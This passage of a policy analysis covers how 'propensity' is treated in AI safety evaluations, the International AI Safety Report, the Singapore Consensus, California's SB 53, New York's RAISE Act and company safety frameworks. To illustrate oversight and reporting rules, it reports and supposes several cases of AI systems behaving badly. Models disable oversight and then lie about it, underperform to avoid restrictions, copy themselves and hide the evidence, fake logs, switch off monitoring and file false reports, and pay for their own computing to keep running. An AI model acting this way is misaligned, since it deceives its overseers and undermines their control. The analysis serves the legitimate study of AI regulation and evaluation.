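In 10,000 runs, the evaluator would expect 10 events instead of 100. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The evaluator could correct for this by dividing by 0.1, but only after finding out how often the model recognised the test, and the model's written reasoning may not show this. The correction would also fail if the most tempting scenarios were the easiest to recognise, which is likely with honeypots.

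A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. If it treats the scenario as a game or fiction, it may play the villain because that seems to fit the plot. Uuk and colleagues consider role-playing a possible explanation for some of the results on self-preservation. A high rate of misbehaviour in a test may therefore overstate the rate in real use.

Their finding on situational awareness gives little reassurance on this point, because situational awareness covers much more than recognising tests, and the finding changes from weakly implausible to weakly plausible if the studies are scored more generously. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies showing that models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them.

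### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

The Code requires a signatory's evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Existing tests come closest to meeting the requirement for reproducibility, which means that another team can repeat a test and get the same result. Other teams can use the published materials from *PropensityBench*, the two-sided model and the battery. But exact repetition will become difficult when companies withdraw the models involved, including those that wrote, labelled or judged the questions.

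Publishing the questions can also make the test less useful, because they can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then reproduce the expected answers or recognise the scenarios. A signatory could publish its method and some examples, and give the full set of scenarios only to the AI Office. The Office could then repeat the test without making the remaining scenarios public.

Internal validity means that the result is sound for the conditions of the test. Sehwag and colleagues sensibly offered two tools with the same purpose, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain which one a model chose. But renaming the tools changed one model's rate by more than 43 percentage points, so a signatory would need to vary names, wording and the order of options before relying on any single rate. It should also try the test on models with known tendencies. Researchers could do this today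 for most of the Code's items, including power-seeking.

External validity is much harder to achieve. For bias and hallucination in a chatbot, a company can draw its test questions from real conversations and compare the results with what it finds through monitoring after release. If a test predicts 50 unauthorised actions in a million tasks and the company records 400, the company knows that the test underestimates the rate and roughly by how much.

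That comparison is of little use for behaviour that is very rare or that the model conceals. A fully realistic test of whether a model would copy itself to outside computers could also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Uuk and colleagues conclude that strong external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties if researchers act responsibly. In such cases a signatory can report how behaviour changes across conditions, but the results don't justify claiming a rate for ordinary use. To measure collusion and mis-coordination, it would first have to build tests with several agents, since none of these studies measures either directly.

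## Propensity in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, describe a harmful propensity as one of three conditions for losing control of an AI system, along with sufficient capabilities and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, consider it useful to assess propensities as well as capabilities. Both documents use "propensity" much as evaluators do, but neither defines the term or has legal force.

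### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provides the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

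The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared as an interim version in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts.

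Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also commented on a draft. Neither full edition recommends specific policies. According to the 2026 disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, the individual writers or the governments that supported the work. A country that nominated a panel member has therefore not agreed to regulate propensities or to use the term.

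Several people worked on both this report and the EU Code. Besides Bengio, they include Nuria Oliver, who was on the advisory panel for the first two versions of the report, and Markus Anderljung, who informally reviewed the third. The two texts are therefore not independent evidence that experts have settled on the same vocabulary.

### How the word entered the report

The word "propensity" doesn't appear on the interim report's contents page. One heading there describes assessments as a way to evaluate "model capabilities and impacts", which leaves out what a model tends to do.

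The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report gave two main requirements for loss of control: much greater AI capabilities, and the use of those capabilities in ways that undermine control. The list of definitions in that section already defined misalignment as an AI's "propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values". The main text gave almost the same definition with "tendency" in place of "propensity", so the report evidently used the two words as synonyms.

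The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report renamed the second requirement "harmful propensity" and added the deployment environment as a third. The 2025 edition had already covered the substance of the third requirement when it noted that the capabilities a system would need depend on its tools, its resources and the safeguards around it.

The 2026 glossary defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". It has no entry for propensity, but it defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and alignment as a propensity to use them in line with these. Neither definition mentions conditions. This omission is a problem for evaluators, because findings about propensity depend even more on the test conditions than findings about capability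 do.

The edition also defines misalignment in other ways. The summary of the section on loss of control describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, while the main text refers to a propensity to exhibit conflicting behaviours. The difference matters for one of the edition's own examples, an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them. Nobody intended that output, so the chatbot's behaviour was misaligned, but the message doesn't show that the chatbot had a goal of blackmailing anyone. A regulator can test for the behaviour much more easily than for the goal.

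Deception is another unclear case. Bengio and colleagues list it as a capability but define it as "behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others". On a literal reading, a model has this capability only if it actually deceives people, which would also make it a propensity. The 2025 edition defined the capability in nearly the same words, and the Code's Glossary, published six months later, has almost identical wording. The Code's drafters may have taken the definition from the report, or both may have taken it from an earlier source. Either way, because the report uses "systematically" in defining a capability, the word is weaker evidence than it first appears that the Code means a propensity.

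### Three conditions for loss of control

Section 2.2.2 of the 2026 edition deals with scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its three conditions are:

- AI systems develop capabilities that could allow them to undermine human control. Examples include planning over long periods, evading oversight and making copies of themselves.
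- The systems have a propensity to use these capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
- People deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

For the third condition, the edition draws on *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) from Apollo Research. The playbook describes a deployment environment by three features: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Access and permissions are affordances in the evaluators' sense, but criticality is not, because it affects how much damage an action would do rather than whether the system can take it.

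A hypothetical agent that maintains a company's servers shows how the conditions combine. The agent is skilled enough to copy itself to rented computers and hide the evidence. It tends to do so when it reads that the company plans to replace it. It also has a company payment card and permission to open accounts. If the company removes the card and the permission, the agent keeps its skill and tendency but has no easy way to rent the computers. If retraining removes the tendency, the agent could still copy itself but normally wouldn't. If the agent can't hide the copying, staff can probably stop it in time.

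Bengio and colleagues state that the three factors "would need to be present" for loss of control, but they don't claim that the three together make it certain. Staff might still notice what the agent is doing, or a second system might block it.

It would be easy to multiply three probabilities and take the result as the risk. Suppose that the chance of sufficient capabilities by some date is 50%, of a harmful propensity 10% and of an enabling environment 40%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them occurring together would be

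0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%.

But if a harmful propensity occurred only when the other two conditions also held, the chance would be 10%. These figures are invented, but the dependence is realistic. More capable systems are more useful, so companies have more reason to give them access to important infrastructure. The 2026 edition also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

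### Whether each condition is necessary

Whether loss of control requires control-undermining capabilities and a harmful propensity depends first on what counts as loss of control. In a footnote, the International AI Safety Report limits its section on the subject to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine control. In "passive" scenarios, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them properly. A bank might let a system approve every loan until no employee understands the criteria well enough to overrule it. The system needs no skill at evading oversight and no tendency to resist anyone. The Singapore Consensus includes passive scenarios in its definition, so under that definition some kinds of loss of control require neither the capabilities nor the propensity.

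Active scenarios require some level of capability, but there is no fixed threshold. A system that can deceive a tired employee may be unable to deceive both an employee and a separate monitoring program. The same model could therefore be capable enough in one company but not in another.

Whether an AI system needs a harmful propensity to escape control depends on how broadly one uses the word "propensity". Someone could design or instruct a system to escape, out of malice or because they think it should be free. Such a system might have no inclination to escape unprompted, but it would still need to be willing to carry out the instruction. Evaluators count that willingness as a propensity, so a harmful propensity is necessary in this broad sense. A test that covers only unprompted misbehaviour could miss that willingness.

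A low propensity may also be enough. Suppose that an agent tries to escape oversight in one task out of a million, independently each time. Over a million tasks, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

For most kinds of harm, a company could accept occasional failures and correct them. But by definition, people may be unable to correct a loss of control. "Harmful propensity" therefore has to include tendencies so weak that an ordinary test would probably not reveal them.

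The environment is also necessary, since a model kept in storage can't do anything. But the words "can gain" make this condition depend partly on capability, because an agent without a password may be skilled enough to steal one. Sharkey and colleagues would count what it could then do among its reachable capabilities. Restricting access is therefore a weaker safeguard against agents that are better at hacking.

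If any of the three conditions is missing, active loss of control should not occur. A company that relies on this has to show that the condition is missing and will remain so. It can check permissions directly, though it may overlook a route around them. It can't prove that a capability is absent, and a low propensity is even harder to establish. The company therefore has good reason to work on all three.

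### Evidence gaps and outdated claims

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control if scaled up. They say the field lacks detailed analysis of how this could happen and estimates of the uncertainty about future capabilities and propensities. Nobody has established how likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards should become mandatory. Capabilities may also combine in ways researchers don't yet understand, so even an agreed threshold would be hard to apply.

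The edition's laboratory evidence is stronger on capability than on propensity. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The edition appropriately discusses this result under capabilities, because the instruction supplied much of the motive. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These experiments come closer to measuring a propensity, but the researchers still supplied the incentive.

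Some statements about AI agents were out of date by December 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the half-hour figure would have reached about 80 minutes by December. By then, leading agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

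The statement that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" is therefore no longer generally accurate. Agents can probably now plan and book travel, which was the edition's example of a task beyond them. A heading in the same section describes persistence (a system's ability to keep operating despite attempts to stop it) as limited to "certain laboratory settings". By July, Casper and Mindermann could cite agents outside the laboratory that earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. An agent's ability to pay for its own computing is only one part of persistence, and it doesn't show that the agent could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

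Longer tasks don't by themselves overturn the edition's broader conclusion that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, but that conclusion needs newer evidence. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann repeated that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, citing the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, then 18 months old. They also cited newer experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown, but described these as early evidence about separate capabilities, not about full loss of control.

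### The citation to the UK AI Security Institute

The 2026 edition puts "propensity to use" in quotation marks and cites the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (reference 732), a plan for the institute's work on testing and safeguards.

The web version of the agenda includes the idea of "propensity to use" but not the phrase. The institute's researchers plan to study "the propensity of these models to engage in severely misaligned actions", such as trying to escape human control permanently. They plan separate "propensity evaluations" for self-preservation, subverting controls and attempts to cause catastrophic harm. They also want new ways to sample behaviour that has a low but non-zero probability, as with the one-in-a-million agent.

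The agenda also contains all three of the report's conditions, though not as a single list. The institute aims to ensure that AI systems "either do not attempt to cause catastrophic events or are unable to do so", which separates propensity from capability. The agenda's section on control adds "affordance restrictions", which limit what a system's environment lets it do.

The AI Security Institute also uses "propensity" more broadly than the report's section on loss of control does. Its researchers asked models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers would suggest "a high propensity to comply" with such requests. Propensity here covers what a model does for a malicious user, as in the work of Shevlane and colleagues.

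The citation directly links the report's second condition to an evaluator's work, but it doesn't show that the phrase came from the agenda. The UK government published the agenda on 6 May 2025, according to the technology trade association techUK (2025). About three months earlier, the January 2025 edition had already defined misalignment as a "propensity to use its capabilities". The report's writers may have added the citation later to support wording they already had.

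The institute was also part of the report's secretariat for both full editions, so the influence could have run in either direction. It could also have run either way for the third condition, because Charlotte Stix, the first author of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, was in the writing group for the 2026 edition. The citations show that evaluators and the report's writers belong to one research community and share its terms, but they are much weaker evidence that a separate body of experts examined the term and chose to adopt it.

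### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report and the EU's AI Act use "systemic risk" in almost opposite ways. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities. The report's 2026 glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A note in the glossary quotes the Act's definition and points out the difference.

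The table compares the report's categories with the four risks that every signatory of the Code has to assess.

| Risk | Category in the 2026 report | One of the Code's four systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes |
| Effects on jobs and wages | Systemic | No |
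| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic | No |

The report does not classify any of the Code's four risks as "systemic", so a company can't cite it for the claim that propensity is a source of systemic risk in the EU sense. That claim comes from the Code's list of propensities. The report does support the narrower claim that a harmful propensity contributes to active loss of control. The Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, so the company can combine the two texts if it makes clear which claim comes from which.

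The January 2025 edition also warned readers about the difference, but less accurately. Bengio wrote there that the Act uses "systemic risks" to refer to models with a high impact on society, based on criteria such as training computation and number of users. Those criteria help determine which models the rules cover, but they don't define the risk itself.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus comes from a series of meetings that the government of Singapore hosts on AI safety research priorities. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (8 May 2025), already had a section called "Dangerous capability and propensity assessment". The second came out in July 2026, after a meeting on 18 and 19 May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government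 testing institutes and the EU's AI Office.

Casper and Mindermann present the 2026 text as a complement to the International AI Safety Report and as "not a policy document". The text's table of terms defines "alignment" and "control" but neither capability nor propensity. The section on loss of control comes closest to a definition, describing propensities as "how often and why AI systems use control-undermining capabilities".

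Evaluators disagree about what a propensity is, and this explanation covers both views. "How often" refers to a frequency, while "why" refers to something closer to the disposition that Voudouris and colleagues want to measure.

The 2026 text still puts capability before propensity. Casper and Mindermann call it "necessary" to assess potentially dangerous capabilities and "also useful" to assess the propensity to use them, because propensity helps determine how likely harm is. They ask for practical thresholds at which a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk, but not, in the same passage, for matching propensity thresholds. Their summary for policymakers, however, calls for assessing both and for defining clear red lines on loss of control. EU law gives capability a similar priority, though the law sets duties while the Consensus ranks research tasks.

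The text's section on evaluation describes the science of measuring propensities and capabilities as "not fully mature" and notes that developers often discover unexpected ones after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, and the model endorsed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Later, Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

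Casper and Mindermann recommend that evaluation reports document the system version, environment, task, elicitation method, success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk. These details matter most for propensity tests, because the rate of a behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured.

### What weight the reports carry under the Code

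The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus are not legally binding. They can still affect what companies do under the EU Code, because the Code refers signatories to outside work when they identify risks.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory listing possible systemic risks must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. The measure doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus, so neither automatically counts as an endorsed initiative. The AI Office could endorse them or include their findings in its own guidance.

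The Code's drafters took international approaches into account in Appendix 1.4, which lists the four risks that every signatory has to assess. They consulted the report's interim edition, which had some influence on which risks they included. This doesn't make the report's later account of propensity binding.

A signatory could use the three conditions to organise its assessment of loss of control, with separate evidence for what the model can do, what it tends to do and what its environment allows. If a signatory tested only capabilities, the AI Office could cite the report when asking why the company had left out propensity. But any finding that the company had failed in its duties would have to be based on the AI Act, with the Code as a guide to what compliance requires.

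## How California and New York law treats a model's own behaviour

Neither California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) contains the word "propensity", though both refer to "capabilities". Where they deal with a model's own behaviour, they mostly describe particular acts, such as deceiving the developer, and require a report after such an act has happened.

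Californian legislators had some exposure to the researchers' vocabulary. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), summarised the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report. The report's January 2025 edition defined misalignment as a propensity, but the committee wrote of a "misalignment between the model's functionality and its intended purpose".

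The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's text. The compromise adopted much of the Californian wording, and the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* contains the amended version.

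Both laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike in the EU, evidence about a model's capabilities can't bring it under these laws if it falls below the computation threshold, and neither can evidence about its propensities.

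### Catastrophic risk

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
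- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The item on crimes resembles the EU Code's item on lawlessness, because both define the behaviour by how the law would treat a human in the model's place. But the Code's standard is "reasonable regard" for legal duties in general, whereas the state laws list four crimes. A prosecutor would find the list easier to apply, but it leaves out most unlawful behaviour, including destroying records that a company must keep.

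The July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk through a "dangerous capability", meaning a model's capacity to do things much like those on this list. The final text instead requires that the incident involve a model "doing" one of the things on the list. The change probably makes little difference to which disasters count, since an unused capacity causes no deaths, but it makes the definition fit harm from a model's own conduct as naturally as harm from its skills.

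The duties to prevent such disasters still start from capability. A large developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds for identifying "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the safeguards it applies as a result. The framework must also describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement comes closer to propensity, because a developer could hardly assess that risk without asking how likely the model is to try, but neither law requires the developer to measure how often it tries.

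### The deception clause

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control, count only if somebody was injured or killed. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a model copied itself to an outside computer and hurt nobody, the developer would therefore not have to report it as a loss of control.

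Only the fourth kind doesn't require harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count. The statute also requires that the deception "demonstrates" a material increase in catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act uses the same words.

The exclusion for tests separates behaviour that evaluators can draw out of a model from behaviour that appears without their help. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 trials in which the model has a motive and an opportunity to lie, and it lies in 2% of them. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to report 1,000 incidents, from which the state would learn little about the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The developer could also reduce that number by testing less. With the exclusion, a developer can search hard for deception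 without each lie it finds counting as an incident.

The legislators' exclusion doesn't quite match the distinction between elicited and unprompted behaviour. If an employee instructs a model to hide its activity from the security team, the deception is prompted but happens outside a test, so the exclusion doesn't apply. It also shouldn't apply if a model falsifies its logs unprompted during a test of its programming skills, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

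It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a propensity test that imitates ordinary work as closely as possible. Evaluators speak of eliciting tendencies as well as capabilities, so in their usage a test that measures deception is designed to elicit it. The exclusion would then remove some of the best evidence about real use, along with results from artificial traps. A regulator could reply that observing a model in normal conditions elicits nothing, and that the exclusion covers only tests that tempt or instruct the model to deceive. The ordinary meaning of "elicit" supports the regulator, but neither law defines the word.

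The July draft did not include the condition about increased risk, so any deception of this kind outside a designed test would have been reportable. The condition greatly narrows the clause, because the deception must increase the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a baseline for that risk or a threshold for the increase. If an incident led a company to raise its estimate of the annual risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the estimate would be ten times as high but still small, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the increase was material.

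Because the law uses the word "demonstrates", it may be enough that the deception reveals an existing danger, since it doesn't have to cause the increase in risk. One lie to a monitoring program may do no damage and still show that the model has some propensity to deceive its monitors. On this reading, the law covers propensity indirectly, because the event is reportable partly for what it reveals about the model's future behaviour.

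### A model that gives false reports

In a hypothetical example, a large developer with offices in both states uses a frontier model to maintain its software for monitoring other AI agents that are skilled at hacking. Each day the model reports whether the monitoring worked.

Evaluators first give the model an urgent task that the monitoring slows down. In 30 of 200 trials, the model switches the monitoring off and reports that everything ran normally. The developer doesn't have to report this as an incident in either state, because the evaluators designed the test to elicit this behaviour.

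The result can still have legal consequences. If it is part of a catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's framework, the developer has to publish a summary of that assessment when it releases the model. It also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so announcing that its models never deceive their monitors would be legally risky. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

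California's whistleblower protection also allows evidence of a dangerous tendency to reach the state before any incident occurs. An employee responsible for assessing risk may report a test result to the Attorney General if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not retaliate. The protection has no exclusion for tests.

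Later the model does the same thing in ordinary use. It switches off the monitoring for six hours while the hacking agents keep working, then files a false report. Staff discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, when both laws will be in force.

The false report deceived the developer about its own monitoring, outside any test. The developer might dispute the increase in risk, for instance because the agents did nothing harmful during the six hours. It would be a weak argument that the incident added nothing because the earlier test had already revealed the problem, since the law requires the deception to demonstrate an increased risk, not to reveal it for the first time. Reporting the incident is the safer course because unmonitored hacking agents could cause very large losses.

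If the facts known that morning are enough to establish an incident, the duties are as follows.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline in this example | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
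| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In both states, an incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California's office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York's from 2028.

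The penalty is for failing to report the deception, which is not itself an offence. A developer that concealed three such incidents could owe up to $3 million in California and up to $7 million in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only each state's Attorney General can sue for these amounts. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones.

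### Naming a tendency or naming an event

Under the EU Code, the developer in this example would have had to consider the 30 false reports in 200 trials when deciding whether the model's risk was acceptable. The state laws would not require an incident report until after the six hours without monitoring. The two approaches overlap, since EU law also requires reports of serious incidents and the state laws also require some risk assessment. But Stix and colleagues describe a similar main difference, noting that SB 53 lists loss of control among the incidents developers have to identify, respond to and report, whereas the Code requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk.

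An event is usually easier to prove than a tendency. A regulator needs only one case and can compare a model's false report with the computer's records. A finding about a tendency depends on how evaluators chose the situations and how many runs they did. Suppose a model deceives its monitors in 1 task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 realistic runs has about a 10% chance of showing this at least once, but a million real tasks should produce about 100 cases.

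However, a company can report only the deceptions it notices. If staff catch 5% of them, they will find about 5 of the 100. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. New York's wording limits this problem slightly, because the reporting period can start before the company reaches a formal conclusion, but it doesn't help if the company never learns the facts.

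A duty to assess tendencies is better for early warning because it can apply before release, when developers can still retrain the model and nobody has been hurt. Its weakness is that there are few good tests for many of the most important tendencies.

A company and a regulator can disagree about whether a test was realistic and what rate of a behaviour is acceptable. People can also dispute how the law classifies an event, even when the facts are clear, as happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. A state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks at first sight like a deceptive technique against the developer.

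KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained the outcome partly by the exclusion for tests, which it described as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test of how well its models could hack isn't obviously one. The exclusion also doesn't apply to the other three kinds of incident. The stronger grounds for not reporting are that the break-in injured nobody and that the faked logs may not have demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

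Neither state defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", which adds to the uncertainty. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition of loss of control, people may raise the alarm over minor failures and miss genuine early signs.

Pre-release tests and incident reports work best together, because tests can warn of a danger and incident reports can show whether the tests were right. California may be moving towards combining them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that the state will have to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

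In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. These recommendations are not yet law. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had called in August for amendments to expand SB 53's safeguards. Independent testing would bring California closer to the EU's approach if the standards covered what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

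New York may be able to go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act authorises the office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough to allow a rule requiring developers to publish the results of propensity tests. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power to accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules.

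### When a company's own promise becomes binding

A large developer also breaks either law, and faces the same maximum penalties, if it fails to comply with its own published framework. A propensity can therefore matter legally in California even though SB 53 never uses the word. For example, if a framework commits the company to withdraw any model that deceives its monitors in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the Attorney General can sue if the company finds a higher rate and leaves the model in use.

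In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The alleged violation is the missing assessment, so the Attorney General wouldn't have to prove that the models were dangerous or tended to escape control.

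The strength of this rule depends on what companies choose to promise. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the framework contains only capability thresholds, the state has no propensity limit to enforce.

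## How AI companies use propensity in their safety frameworks and reports

The Code lets signatories include propensities in their systemic risk tiers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have not published such a tier. In their 2026 frameworks, these companies mostly use a model's capabilities to decide when it needs closer scrutiny, and consider its propensities later, when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. xAI had a numerical limit on one propensity, lying under pressure, but dropped it in the framework that took effect in June 2026.

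### Thresholds and release decisions

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, 8 July), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026; published 28 May), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, 17 April) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026; took effect 30 June).

| Company | Basis of the published thresholds | Role of propensity in release decisions | Signed the Code's safety chapter? |
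|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability or usage | Part of the safety argument, with no set limit | Yes |
| OpenAI | Capability | No separate condition | Yes |
| Google | Capability | Can justify release by itself at one threshold | Yes |
| xAI | Tiers not published | Tested, with no published limit | Yes, but no other chapter |

xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Its 2026 framework mentions risk tiers but doesn't set them out, so outsiders can't tell whether they include propensities.

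The documents also differ in purpose. OpenAI's is the public summary of its Framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Its SB 53 compliance framework, for example, contains what Anthropic calls a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities", which covers sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic has written that the Frameworks under the Code build on its policy, so the policy is a reasonable guide to its approach.

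**Google** gives propensity the clearest role. A model reaches Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Below that threshold, Google considers the misalignment risk acceptable regardless of how the model tends to behave, because the model lacks the skills to do much harm.

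Google can justify releasing a model above the threshold in two ways. It can show that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, taking the model's propensities into account, or it can judge the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. Google doesn't offer the second option for models that substantially accelerate AI research. Those models also need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

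Google gives no rate for "very unlikely", and outsiders can't check its judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, is positive about the new version overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

**Anthropic** sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The systems must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences "if directed toward this goal". Propensity is not part of the threshold, because this condition assumes the goal and concerns only what the system could do to achieve it. The access is an affordance, which is why Anthropic refers to a "capability or usage threshold".

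Once a system reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage. The argument could include evidence that the system lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, along with internal restrictions, monitoring and tests showing that it couldn't commit sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It commits more firmly to describing its models' capabilities and propensities in public Risk Reports every three to six months.

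Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter in form but no closer to setting a limit on propensity. The first version defined capability levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

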